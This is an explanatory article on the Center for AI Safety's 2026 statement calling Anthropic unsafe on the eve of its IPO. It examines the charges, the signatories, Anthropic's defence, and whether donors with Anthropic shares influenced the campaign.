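On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and a coalition of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself even as it warns that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they write, calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

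CAIS made three more specific charges against Anthropic, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026). CAIS said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February the company had dropped promises to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when to slow development or add safeguards.

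The signatories disagree about many other things. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of groups that want to pause AI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said they all saw a danger in any company that equates its own dominance with "the greater good."

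CAIS gave two accounts of its role. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that it had "joined" the coalition. The Next Web's Constantin reported that CAIS organized the statement. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of CAIS's newsletter, credited CAIS with leading it and put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS, so Constantin's account is correct. "Joined" is accurate only in that Hendrycks also signed, and it makes the coalition look more spontaneous than it was.

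Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the statement. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives," the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That defense does not address CAIS's complaint that Anthropic had weakened the policy.

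A fuller defense is that a safety-minded company needs to sell leading models to study them and influence its competitors. One commenter, apparently an Anthropic employee, made a version of this point in a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. The commenter was replying to a different critical essay. They disputed many of its factual claims, disagreed with its author about whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy, and wrote that they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years ago. The disagreement with CAIS is partly about whether a company can join a race without speeding it up.

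The statement was a sharp change from 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive signed CAIS's warning about extinction. Hendrycks explained a related change in his own position at a conference in New York on the day the new statement came out. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. He now wanted "a more blunt intervention", an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialized models such as those that predict protein shapes.

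Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state." Hendrycks attributes his change of mind to political defeats, not to donors. This is his own account, but it fits CAIS's history, including the veto of SB 1047.

The panel's moderator said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. One of his known roles was at xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, signed the statement. Critics could therefore ask whether CAIS singled out Anthropic partly because its own leaders had ties to a rival. The coalition says on its website that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that it targets Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

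### What CAIS's donors had invested in Anthropic

CAIS's three largest known early sources of money all had a stake in Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round, and Schmidt's philanthropic organization later paid for CAIS's prize competition.

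Moskovitz was also a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. He and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The value of the shares may still affect how much Moskovitz and Tuna can give away. No published figure is known for Tallinn's current stake.

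CAIS led a campaign against Anthropic on the day before the largest public offering ever. This is the best evidence that these donors did not steer CAIS to protect their investments, though it does not rule out steering by other donors or for other motives.

However, CAIS had little funding from these donors left to lose. FTX had collapsed, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CAIS, and Tallinn's grants had become small. A charity that still relied on those donors for most of its budget might have behaved differently.

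The investors may also have disliked the statement less than their shares would suggest. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Neither he nor Tallinn was listed as a signatory on 18 November, but three leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, were. Both men seem to have bought shares partly to influence how AI developed, so the share price alone does not show what they wanted.

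Selection explains why CAIS and these donors agreed at first that advanced AI was dangerous, but not why CAIS turned on Anthropic, which two of them had backed as a safer alternative. Leadership explains this better, because CAIS was willing to offend past donors and possible future ones. But if leadership set the new course, donors who liked it should also have appeared, and none has done so publicly. Such donors may still exist, since CAIS's donors for 2026 are mostly unknown. Some may dislike Anthropic or even have encouraged the campaign.

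CAIS was also risking future funding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is more than 15,000 times what CAIS spent in 2024. Many employees will also have shares to give, although most cannot sell or donate the bulk of them until spring 2027. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new AI wealth.

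Other AI safety groups had the same reason to be careful. Hendrycks reportedly said that some of them feared losing funding, though he does not seem to have published names or evidence. The incentive is real, and the list of signatories fits it to some extent, since nobody on it gave an affiliation with METR or the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example. But people at those groups may simply disagree with the statement, and an organization that tests AI models may avoid signing because it needs companies to cooperate. Ties to a funder also did not deter everyone. Mark Nitzberg signed as director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start with a large grant.

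Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the offering made many effective altruists, or people sympathetic to them, very rich. Charities have a different reason to be cautious about this money, because the last fortune expected to transform the field came from FTX, which collapsed. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that possible recipients, including Coefficient, remain well aware of this.

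Tallinn's next grants will be a better test than the statement. If he continues to support CAIS after its attack on Anthropic, that would be good evidence that his grants do not depend on protecting his investment. If he stops, the reason will be harder to identify, because his support had already fallen by more than 90 percent between 2024 and 2026.
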